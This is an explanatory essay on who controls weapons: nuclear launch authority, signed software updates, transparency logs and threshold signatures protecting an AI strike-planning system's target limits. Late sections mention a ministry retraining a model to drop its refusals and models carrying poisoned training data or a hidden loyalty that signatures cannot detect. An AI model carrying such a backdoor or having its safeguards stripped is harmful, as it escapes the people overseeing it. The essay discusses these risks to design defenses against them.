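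Routine also weakens the rule. The Associated Press reported in October 2013 that crews at two missile bases had each left their launch center's blast door open that year while one officer slept. The door keeps intruders out, and both officers are supposed to be awake when it is open. Neither lapse led to any harm, which is probably why such habits form.

The worst documented failure involved no conspirator. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles that were supposed to have dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The people who collected the missiles didn't check them properly, and the officer who inspected them before the flight looked only under the wing with the dummies. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the nuclear weapons were missing from their bunker. Several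 teams had handled the missiles, but the extra people didn't prevent the mistake because they all believed the warheads were dummies.

Two officers who approve a strike plan from an AI system could make the same kind of mistake. If both read the same summary, the second signature adds little unless one of them checks the target against a source that the system did not produce.

War can also remove protections that were in place beforehand. Blair and colleagues explain that launch crews have the keys in peacetime but lack the unlock codes, which arrive with an order. For a limited strike, a selective code unlocks only particular missiles. A president who feared losing contact might instead release the universal code, which would unlock them all. Crews and command posts could then launch further strikes without going back to the president. If the president later changed his mind, new codes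 would have to be carried to each base and submarine, which often takes a full day at the missile fields and can take weeks for submarines at sea. Blair and colleagues argue that the danger of unauthorized use therefore rises just when leaders most want to keep a war small, though they do not suggest that officers are waiting for such a chance.

### The order that nobody has to approve

All these precautions are meant to ensure that officers carry out valid orders and no others. The Air Force's standard on deliberate launches exempts those "directed by competent authority". For safety design, it also treats targeting data as valid when it arrives through national command channels. Engineers must protect the data from tampering in transit, but they do not design the weapon to check the choice of target.

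To order a nuclear launch, the president reads a response from the authorization card to a duty officer in the Pentagon's command center. If the response is correct, the center sends the order directly to the crews. No senior officer has a formal veto. The president may consult advisers but doesn't need their approval, according to the Congressional Research Service, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026).

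This arrangement is called sole authority, and it began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military not to drop any more atomic bombs on Japan without his express permission. Many supporters still value sole authority because it keeps the decision with an elected civilian and leaves officers in no doubt about whose order counts. They might ask whether a general who could veto a launch could also insist on one.

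The other main argument is speed. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less. A president who wanted to launch American land-based missiles before they were destroyed would have only minutes to decide. Congress could not assemble in that time, and even a short search for the defense secretary might use most of it.

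The need for speed is a much weaker argument for sole authority when no attack is on its way. The Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), an opinion article, argues against sole authority by citing President Trump's conduct during the war with Iran. On April 7, 2026, Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The article notes that even the conventional attack on Iran required planning by many civilian and military officials, whereas one person could order a nuclear attack in a few minutes. It proposes that the president consult senior cabinet members and congressional leaders where possible, with exceptions for a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack.

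In October, shortly before the midterm elections, more than 200 groups asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorize nuclear weapons against Iran. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* reports that on October 15 Trump had said he would not use them. The groups replied that his policies changed often.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, so defenders of the present system can say that it contains a human check. General Robert Kehler, who once led the command responsible for American nuclear forces, wrote that members of the military must follow legal orders from competent authority (Dagens, *Report says, Trump was denied access to the nuclear codes*). But when senators asked Kehler in 2017 what would happen next if he told a president that he was not ready to proceed, he said he didn't know exactly.

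Officers' ability to object to a launch order is a weak check in practice. Few officers have the legal training to object, and the president can dismiss them. Launch crews know very little about why an order has come. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. It had a reason to react this way, because a crew that stopped to judge every order would ruin the speed and certainty the system exists to provide. But the reaction also shows how little the system relies on the judgment of the two people who carry out the order.

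### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Twice, senior officials worried enough about a president to try to make sure they were consulted before an order was carried out. In August 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on any nuclear order from the White House. The instruction was not tested before Nixon resigned, and accounts of it rest largely on later recollections rather than a published order.

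On January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gathered the senior officers of the Pentagon's command center. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021) reports that Milley went over the nuclear launch procedure, told the officers that he had to be involved, and asked each one to confirm it. Milley told the Senate that September that he knew he was not in the chain of command, only in the chain of communication as the president's adviser. He said he had assured House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that although the president has sole authority to order a launch, other people are involved in carrying it out.

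In both episodes, which many people found reassuring, the safeguard depended on a particular official being in office and on subordinates obeying him. If Schlesinger did give that instruction, he changed the control of nuclear weapons by himself, in secret, and without clear authority. The president could have cancelled it with a phone call had he known. Milley's position was easier to defend, since procedure already included him as an adviser, but an adviser has no power to stop an order.

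A similar story circulated in April 2026, when a former CIA analyst claimed that General Dan Caine, the second chairman of the Joint Chiefs after Milley, had blocked Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called the claim false, and nobody has produced evidence for it.

### A consent requirement in law

Members of Congress have been trying since 2017 to require congressional consent before a president uses nuclear weapons first. Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced the latest Senate version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, in January 2025. Its central clause, which Sirota reproduces in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, forbids federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint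 Chiefs have already confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies.

Read literally, the bill would stop a president from launching while enemy missiles were still in the air, since no strike would yet have occurred. It would also prevent a nuclear response to a conventional invasion of an ally unless Congress had declared war and approved it. Supporters may welcome both results, but those who think allies' safety depends on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first will object to at least the second.

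Sirota thinks a president might ignore the law, but that it would still give officers grounds to reject an order that came without proof of congressional approval. This is the bill's most useful feature, because a lawyer at Strategic Command could ask whether Congress had voted, instead of having to argue about proportionality or self-defense in a few minutes. The bill's other safeguard is weaker, because the president can dismiss both officials who would have to confirm an attack.

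The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 (2025) listed the Senate version as still in committee in March 2026, and in May the tracker wtfvote.us (2025) showed no action on the House version since its referral to committee. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill (U.S. Senate, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes*, 2025), but it did not become law. A separate proposal, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require officials to certify some strikes in advance.

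Even a majority in both houses may not be enough to restrain a president. In June 2026 the House voted 215–208 and the Senate 50–48 to order American troops out of the war with Iran. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) notes that the resolution lacked the force of law and that the war continued. A statute would have that force, but the president can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. A law that restrains the president therefore usually needs the president's agreement.

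### India and Britain

India gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to a group. In a statement of January 4, 2003, its government said that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorize their use. An Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the Political Council's directions. The government also said it had approved arrangements for alternate chains of command in case an attack killed the leaders.

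The statement did not explain how the council votes or whether a member can block the prime minister. The council's members are generally understood to be senior cabinet ministers, whom a prime minister can usually replace. A minister from a coalition partner would be harder to dismiss, because the partner could bring down the government. India's council therefore guarantees a discussion among several people, but whether any of them has a veto depends on the prime minister's political position.

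For many years India also reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles, with civilian scientists holding the nuclear cores and the armed forces holding the launchers. Several organisations had to cooperate before anyone could fire. The separation became less practical as India acquired both canister-sealed missiles and submarines that carry ready-to-use weapons. India can accept some delay in launching because its stated policy is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation.

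Britain, like the United States, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to one person. The government says that only the prime minister can authorize their use. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. No officer on board can launch alone, but the officers would be carrying out one politician's decision, possibly after that politician's death. Parliament or the prime minister's own party can remove a prime minister faster than Congress can remove a president, but not within the few minutes that a launch takes.

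### A second person whom the first cannot command

The two-person rule works against a rogue technician because the second technician doesn't take orders from the first. But a commander can give both the same order, and the rule then ensures, as intended, that they carry it out correctly. Adding more crews makes an unauthorized launch less likely but gives no one a say over an authorized order.

American bombs intended for allied aircraft come closer to having an independent second party. Under the 1996 Department of Defense manual, American custodians hand over a bomb only after a valid order has come through both NATO's channel and an American one. The allied crew answers to its own government, which can refuse to let it fly. The president cannot dismiss that government, but he can send an American bomber from somewhere else. The ally therefore controls whether its own aircraft is used,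 but not whether the United States uses nuclear weapons.

The same distinction applies to the strike-planning system's ban on targets at home. A two-person rule for the limits file would stop a bribed technician from redrawing the border alone, and might catch a typing error. But if the minister ordered the change, both technicians would have a valid instruction. One might refuse, as some officers might refuse an illegal launch, but the minister could assign someone else within a day.

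## Signed software updates: how a device rejects an unapproved change

An army can build each computer that holds a limits file to install a new version only if that version carries a valid signature from an approved key. Engineers call this a signed update. The army needs this check because it can't post two trusted people beside every computer. Phones and game consoles already work this way, and the method protects a list of border coordinates as well as an operating system.

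### One change to the limits file

Suppose enemy troops have crossed the border and hold a strip of land 20 kilometres deep. The strike-planning system uses version 41 of the limits file, which forbids every strike inside the border. The ministry decides to allow strikes in the occupied strip for 30 days, and an officer writes version 42.

The ministry's computer first calculates the file's hash, a short number used as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1. Changing one digit of one coordinate changes about half of those bits. To find a different file with the same hash, a forger would have to try about 2^256 files, or roughly 10^77. A dishonest officer inside the ministry has an easier task, because he can prepare two files with the same hash, one innocent and one harmful, and submit the innocent one for signature. That still takes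 about 2^128 attempts, which would take a machine making a billion billion attempts a second about ten trillion years.

Next the ministry signs the hash. RSA, a widely used signature method, works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. Suppose the ministry publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If the hash is 5, the ministry raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check it, the planning system raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. A forger could work out the secret 7 here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in a practical time.

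A large quantum computer could factor the numbers that keep RSA signatures secure. In 2022 the US National Security Agency therefore told operators of national security systems, which include weapons, to start moving software and firmware to quantum-resistant signatures immediately and to use only those signatures by 2030. Weapons need the change early because they stay in service for decades, often with the original key built in.

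The signed file can travel by radio or on a memory stick, through people the ministry doesn't trust. They can block it, but if they alter it, the signature no longer matches. When the file arrives, the planning system calculates the hash itself and checks the signature with a public key it has held since manufacture. It then reads the version number from the signed part of the file. Since 42 is higher than 41, the system continues.

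The version check matters more after the war. Version 43 restores the full ban, but version 42 still has a valid signature. An officer planning a coup could reinstall version 42 and bomb a rebellious town in the old war zone. To prevent this, which is called a rollback attack, the system stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. It must keep that number in a counter that can only go up. Otherwise the officer could restore the whole disk from an old backup, including the old number.

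If every check succeeds, the system installs the file between missions and logs the version, the hash, the time and the key that signed it.

### Secure boot

Someone who can't forge a signature may try to alter the program that checks it. Secure boot applies the same check to every piece of software from the moment the computer starts.

The first code a device runs is stored in permanent memory inside the chip, where nobody can rewrite it. The manufacturer also stores a public key, or the hash of one, in the chip, often by burning tiny fuses. The first code uses the key to check the signature on the boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system, and runs the boot loader only if the signature is valid. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way, the operating system checks the planning software, and the planning software checks the limits file. If a technician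 edits the planning software to skip checking the limits file, the operating system will not start it.

Every check in the chain depends on the boot code that runs first. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in this code that affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X. The code is permanent so that attackers can't rewrite it, which meant that Apple couldn't repair the phones already sold. Secure boot also checks programs only when they load, so an attacker who exploits a bug in a running program can change its behaviour until the next restart.

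On many ordinary computers, the owner can turn off secure boot or install a different key. The protection then depends on who set up the machine, unless the chip is built to block such changes, even by the owner.

### Stolen keys and stale files

If a device relies on a single signing key, whoever steals that key can approve any update. The Update Framework, a public specification for protecting software updates, limits what a thief can do with any one key. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel. They had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software on Linux computers.

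The framework divides signing among four roles. The root role lists the trusted keys for every role, including its own. The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install. The snapshot role signs a list of the versions that belong together, and the timestamp role frequently re-signs a short statement of which list is current. Each role can have several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of them. An automated process uses the timestamp key, so that key has to stay on a connected computer, but it can't be used to approve files. The keys that can approve files should stay offline.

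These roles block several attacks that a simple signature check would miss:

| Attack | What the attacker does to the limits | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Sends version 42 again after version 43 is in force | The stored version number |
| Freeze | Blocks version 43, so that version 42 stays in use | An expiry date on the signed statements |
| Mix-and-match | Pairs the current rule with an old map of the border | The signed list of versions that belong together |
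| Fast-forward | Signs an absurdly high version number with stolen keys, so that genuine files look old | Replacing the keys and clearing the stored numbers |

Expiry dates require regular re-signing, which Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, an explanation from an open-source signing project, calls "by far the most controversial part" of the design because it addresses a narrow threat. The threat is not narrow for a military limit, because an officer who prefers the wartime rule has reason to disconnect the device from the network before the peacetime rule arrives.

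When a statement expires, The Update Framework stops the update and reports a possible freeze attack. It leaves any further response to the software that uses it, so the designer of the planning system has to decide what happens to version 42 after its 30 days. If version 42 stays in force, the officer's trick works. If the system returns to the full ban, an enemy who jams the radio for a month can make the occupied strip safe from attack. A state that worries more about coups than about jamming would choose the ban. Either way, the system needs a clock that its operators can't turn back.

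The framework also lets the targets role delegate part of its authority. For example, a national mapping office could sign corrections to the border coordinates but not changes to the rule itself. A stolen mapping key would still be dangerous, because a thief could use it to redraw the border so that the capital falls outside it.

If a thief steals a key, the root role signs a new list without it. A new list of root keys needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one three, at least two keys from the old list and three from the new list must sign. A device that has been switched off for years downloads and checks each list in turn. But a thief who steals enough root keys to meet the minimum can appoint new signers, and the specification describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible".

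The legitimate holder of the root keys has the same power. If the ministry holds enough of them, it can give a court a targets key and later remove it, and every device will accept the change. A second signature on the limits file therefore protects very little unless the ministry also needs someone else's consent to change the list of signers.

### Uptane, the version for vehicles

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the brakes and locks. Carmakers want to send each vehicle its own combination of software, which requires an online system that signs instructions on demand. But signing keys kept online are easier to steal than keys kept offline. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes how earlier designs forced carmakers to choose between tailoring updates and surviving a break-in.

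Uptane, an adaptation of The Update Framework for ground vehicles, uses two sources of signed information. The Image repository holds all the approved software, and people update it fairly rarely, using offline keys. The Director repository is an automated service that selects which of those files each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer compares the signed information from both repositories and installs a file only if they match on its length, its hash and certain other details. Someone who breaks into the Director alone can't introduce new software, because the Image repository has no signed information for it.

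Such an intruder can still choose among approved files. In the strike-planning case, a brigade in the occupied strip might have a looser limits file than the garrison in the capital. An intruder who controlled the Director could send the brigade's file to the garrison, and both repositories would show it as genuine. Uptane recommends that the signed information specify which hardware each file suits. A ministry could also name the permitted units in each signed file, so that the garrison's computer would reject the brigade's file.

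After each update attempt, whether or not it succeeds, the computer being updated produces a signed report containing the hash of its installed software and noting any attack it detected. The report also includes a number that changes every time, so no one can reuse an old report. The main computer collects the reports for the Director, which compares them with its inventory.

Some small computers can't run all these checks, so Uptane allows them to verify only the Director's signature on the list of files. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* states that such a computer "has no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". If a drone's flight controller worked this way, a thief with the old key could keep using it after the army had replaced it everywhere else.

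The standard mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible uses. It also assumes that vehicles can connect to the servers, and lists long periods offline as a problem because a vehicle can miss replacement keys. A family car has this problem only occasionally, but military vehicles would face it routinely in a war where both sides jam radios.

### A log that others can read

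None of these checks stops a ministry from secretly signing a special file for one unit. A transparency log makes that hard to hide. It is a list that the operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The planning system would install a limits file only with proof that the file's hash is in the log.

The proof can be short. The log's computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one number remains at the top. Changing any entry changes the top number. In a log of about a million entries, a device can check that one of them is present with just 20 other hashes (640 bytes), because 2^20 is about a million. A dishonest operator might show the device one list and the public another, so independent observers compare and sign the top numbers they see.

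Web browsers already rely on such logs to check the certificates that identify websites. In 2015, Google found through public logs that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. The certificate had a valid signature, so without the logs Google might never have learned of it.

The ministry could publish the hash in a military log without publishing the file. It would add a random number to the file before hashing it, so that a foreign intelligence service couldn't test guesses about the contents. Outsiders would see when the limits changed. A cleared legislative committee could then demand the file, hash it and compare the result with the log entry. The ministry couldn't hand over a harmless substitute, because the substitute's hash wouldn't match.

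But a log exposes a change without preventing it, and a coup may be over before anyone reads the entry. A designer could make the planning system wait, say, three days after a change appears in the log before installing it. Only changes that enlarge the permitted area would have to wait, and those that shrink it could take effect immediately. For a map, software can tell the two apart by checking whether the new area lies wholly inside the old one. The delay would protect the capital's residents, but if invaders reached the capital, the army would have to wait three days before it could use the system to plan strikes on them.

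### Signing a model's weights

No one can tell by reading a file of model weights that someone has removed a refusal, whereas a moved border is visible in a limits file. Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights", which an attacker can alter with serious effects on the models' users. Checking a signature at least shows that the weights file has changed.

In April 2025, engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released a tool that signs and verifies models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that hosts the project, points out that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. Signing lets the second team check what it received. Users can sign with an ordinary key pair or through Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming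 the Wild West of ML* shows a check that requires both the signer's claimed identity and the service that vouched for it.

Checking the weights is practical even for very large models. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills two terabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes, and several computers working on different parts would take less time. An armed force could therefore check the weights each time it loads the model, though not before every plan.

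*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, extends signing towards tamper-proof records about models. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and allied cyber agencies issued non-binding guidance advising organisations that deploy AI systems to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where files came from and that nobody had altered them.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore their hash, so the vendor's signature no longer matches. If the ministry's computers accept only the vendor's key, they will reject a model that the ministry has retrained to drop its refusals. If they also accept the ministry's key, the ministry can sign the retrained model itself. The ministry's administrators normally decide which keys its computers accept.

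### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature confirms that a model file is the one its creators signed. It does not confirm that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators", which is how Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the aim of signing. If someone poisoned the training data or gave the model a hidden loyalty before its release, the creators would sign it without knowing it had been tampered with.

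In 2020, Russian intelligence officers spread hostile code through signed updates to Orion, a program that helped large organisations manage their networks. They had broken into SolarWinds, the American company that made Orion, and inserted the code while its computers were assembling the program, before the company signed it. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because SolarWinds had made it. As many as 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, and the intruders went on to break into several US government departments.

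Update systems don't usually examine what they deliver. The Update Framework treats the files as "opaque", and Uptane lists malware inside a trusted package as outside its scope. Someone would therefore have to check each update before signing it. For the limits file, that would mean plotting the new border on a map and comparing it with the old one. For a model, it would mean testing whether the model still refuses what it should, which takes longer and gives a less certain answer.

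A correct limits file can also fail if the system using it receives false information. Suppose a drone follows a lorry through the suburbs of the capital while someone feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals. The drone reports the lorry as 30 kilometres beyond the border. The planning system compares that position with a properly signed map and approves the strike. A missile that homes in on the lorry's image then hits it in the suburbs. Signing the drone's messages would prove that they came from the drone, but the position would still be wrong. Checking the location a second way, such as by matching the camera's view to a stored map, would make the deception harder.

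A ministry that owns the computers can still replace the software that checks updates, or run the computers without it. Uptane does not cover physical tampering, and it acknowledges that vehicle owners can replace the manufacturer's control units with other companies' products.

### Who may reprogram an F-35

A state can own a weapon without controlling its software, as with the F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allies fly. Partner countries supply parts and some can assemble the aircraft, but Shephard Media reports that none has deep access to the core software, which remains American and is held mainly by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

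The aircraft also needs mission data files, which describe the radars and other threats a pilot may meet. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that the jet uses this information to identify threats and choose a route where enemy radar is least likely to detect it. A fighter with old data can still fly, but the enemy is more likely to see it and shoot it down.

Allies prepare much of this data in the United States. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* describes three laboratories under the US Air Force. One, for Australia, Canada and Britain, had 40 British, 20 Australian and 30 American staff. Another had 8 Italians, 7 Norwegians and 35 Americans. A third, with 40 Americans, served the other foreign operators. The allies paid for all the work, but US policy barred them from running independent tests outside the continental United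 States. Some tasks were also reserved for US citizens. In May 2026 a new American squadron took over the work, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026).

This arrangement gives allies some freedom. *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, Aronson's report for the US Air Force, says Italy has completed a mission data file on its own. *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab*, by Jennings, cites a company official who says the shared laboratory lets Australia, Britain and Canada reprogram their data quickly for sovereign missions. But that laboratory is in the United States, and Washington refused in 2009 to let Britain have its own, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

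Israel negotiated an exception that lets it install software developed in Israel, operate its jets outside the American logistics network and carry out major maintenance itself. It still needs spare parts from abroad. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, found no other country with the right to install its own software.

In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European news outlets revived a rumour that Washington could disable allied F-35s remotely. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) recounts online claims of a hidden backdoor in the jet's eight million lines of code. Belgium's defence chief, General Frederik Vansina, said his country had no indication that the jets could be disabled remotely. Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently* includes a statement from the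 Swiss defence department that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence.

The Pentagon's F-35 office followed on March 18 with a statement, reproduced in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, that "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) noted that two allies had just publicly said they were reconsidering their future fighter purchases. Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* calls the idea of a kill switch "a false narrative." All these officials and companies had an interest in calming buyers, but nobody has produced evidence that their denials are false.

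The denials concern a remote command to disable the jet and don't answer the more practical worry that the United States could stop sending parts, data and software updates. TWZ argues that a fleet cut off from these would soon lose much of its ability to fight and then become unusable. In 2019 Washington expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had paid for.

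The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said in February 2026 that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone means defeating the checks that restrict it to approved software. Tuinman didn't explain how anyone would do this to a fighter, and may have been speaking figuratively. Trevithick accepts that it may be technically possible, but points out that jailbreaking the jet wouldn't provide mission data or spare parts, and might prompt the United States to cut off both.

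A buyer that removed the software checks from an F-35 couldn't keep the aircraft flying for long. A language model has no parts that wear out, so if a ministry held the weights and removed the checks around them, its copy would keep working even if the vendor refused to send improvements. The ministry is much more dependent if the model runs only on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can end access within hours. In both cases the supplier can cut off support without the buyer's agreement, so this kind of control restrains the weapon's owner by giving another party the power to act alone.

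## Requiring several parties to approve a change

A supplier that controls the updates can stop a weapon's owner from loosening a limit, but it can also loosen the limit by itself. A k-of-n approval rule requires at least k of n named parties to approve any change, so neither the supplier nor the owner can act alone. For example, the ministry, a court and a legislative committee could each hold a key for the limits file, and the strike-planning system would accept a new version only if two of them approved. Engineers can build such a rule by making the device count separate signatures, by splitting one key into shares, or by letting the parties sign jointly without ever assembling the key.

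### Counting separate signatures

In the simplest version, each party has its own signing key and the planning system stores all three public keys. When a new file arrives, the system checks each signature and counts how many different parties signed, so that the ministry cannot be counted twice by signing twice.

The record then shows who approved each change. The parties can also use equipment from different makers, so that one flaw doesn't expose every key. And the device can enforce more specific rules than 2-of-3. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, the court and the committee could change the file against the ministry's wishes. To prevent this, a designer could require the ministry's signature plus one of the other two. Whatever the rule, changing the list of signers should require at least as many approvals as changing the file.

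### Splitting one key into shares

Some devices can check only one signature, but the parties can still share control by splitting the signing key so that none of them has all of it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method for doing this in 1979, based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret key is 6. The person who sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, picks another number at random, say 5, and uses the line f(x) = 6 + 5x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder. The dealer calculates three points on the line:

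- f(1) = 11, so the ministry receives (1, 11)
- f(2) = 16, so the court receives (2, 16)
- f(3) = 21, which leaves 4, so the committee receives (3, 4)

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and any two parties can work it out. The ministry and the court see that the line rises by 5 in one step, from 11 to 16, so one step back from 11 gives 6. The court and the committee see it go from 16 to 4, a change of −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17, so two steps back from 16 also give 6. The ministry and the committee see a change of −7 over two steps. Modulo 17, that is the same as 10, or 5 per step, so one step back from 11 again gives 6.

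The ministry learns nothing about the secret from its own share. A line through (1, 11) could start at any of the 17 possible secrets, each with a different slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real schemes replace 17 with a number more than 75 digits long. To require three parties instead of two, the dealer adds an x² term with a random coefficient, which turns the line into a curve that takes three points to determine.

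To use the key, the parties have to combine two shares on one computer, which then holds the whole key. A technician or malware can copy the key there and later sign any file without anyone's approval. That computer is a single point of failure, and so is the dealer's, which held the whole key at the start.

### Signing without assembling the key

With a threshold signature, each party uses its share of the signing key to make part of a signature, and the parts add up to a complete one. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies a widely known version in which the parties exchange messages in two rounds.

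A simplified version works with the shares above. For the ministry and the court, the secret equals twice the ministry's share minus the court's (2 × 11 − 16 = 6). Each can calculate its own part of that sum without revealing its share.

The scheme also needs two public numbers, here 8 and 103. The public key is the remainder when 8 to the power of the secret is divided by 103. The secret is 6, and 8⁶ is 262,144, so the public key is 9. The remainders for successive powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, so the arithmetic modulo 17 still works.

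1. The ministry picks a fresh random number, 3, and publishes the remainder of 8³, which is 100. The court picks 9 and publishes the remainder of 8⁹, which is 76. Multiplying 100 by 76 and dividing by 103 leaves 81.
2. Both parties hash the limits file together with 81 and the public key. Suppose the result is 4. The ministry calculates 3 + 4 × 2 × 11 = 91, which leaves 6 modulo 17. The court calculates 9 − 4 × 16 = −55, which leaves 13. The two parts add up to 19, which leaves 2.

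The signature is the pair 81 and 2. To check it, the planning system calculates 8² = 64. It then divides 81 × 9⁴ = 531,441 by 103 and also gets a remainder of 64, so it accepts the file. Someone who held the whole secret would have produced the same signature, but nobody held it. The random numbers hide the shares, and each party must use a new one for every signature. In real FROST, each signer uses two, which stops a dishonest signer from forging a signature by running many signings at once.

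The parties can also create the shares together, so that no dealer has the key. Shoup (2025) describes a simple tool for this that suits groups of up to about 13. The tool can also help the parties issue new shares when members join or leave, without changing the public key on the devices. Former members then need to destroy their old shares, because enough of them acting together could still sign.

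The *FROST Interactive Explainer* points out that the finished signature looks like an ordinary one. This helps with old devices but hurts oversight, because nobody can tell from the signature which parties signed or whether the key was ever split. A ministry that had secretly kept the whole key could produce signatures that look the same, so the other parties would have to take part in creating the key. For a military limits file, separate signatures are usually better if the devices can handle them.

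Threshold methods are also still maturing. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on standards for them. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that researchers still use varying definitions of security for threshold encryption, a related method in which several parties must cooperate to decrypt data.

### Choosing k and n

Threshold schemes assume that an attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold. IRTF's *FROST* (2023), an earlier draft of the specification, states this assumption. Whether it holds depends on how many signers there are and who they are.

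Suppose there are five signers and any three can approve a change. Each would wrongly consent to a bad change with probability 0.1, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three signers from five, so the chance that exactly three consent is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding the chances that four or five consent brings the probability that the bad change is approved to about 0.0086. Suppose also that the ministry needs a good change quickly and can reach each signer with probability 0.9. The chance of reaching at least three is about 0.991.

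| Rule | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.991 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0005 | 0.919 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.590 |

The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-2 on both counts, because it requires one more approval and can proceed without two of its signers. The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes that every signer approves a good change when asked. If each signer had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance of a good change passing would fall to about 0.95 for 3-of-5 and 0.66 for 2-of-2.

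These figures hold only if the signers decide independently. If one official can dismiss three of the five signers and appoint replacements, that official can pass any change, and the device will accept the three signatures as valid. Controlling only one or two signers is also dangerous. An official who controls one signer needs two of the other four, which has a probability of about 0.05. An official who controls two needs only one of the remaining three, and the probability rises to 0.27.

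Even without pressure, signers can all make the same mistake if they rely on one source, like two officers reading the same summary. Wei and Shu argue that having a human somewhere in the process is not enough to preserve human authority, and that staff must be able to see which model version, data and rules shaped an output. Signers similarly need to see exactly what they are approving. Each should plot the new border from the file with its own software, because a map supplied by the ministry might not match the file.

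### Who could hold a key

A legislative committee is an obvious choice for one of the approvers because the executive can't dismiss its members. However, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee secret military work. Committee members from the leader's own party may also approve whatever the leader wants. In the United States, a committee veto over Pentagon software would probably face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that one house of Congress can't overturn an executive decision by its own vote.

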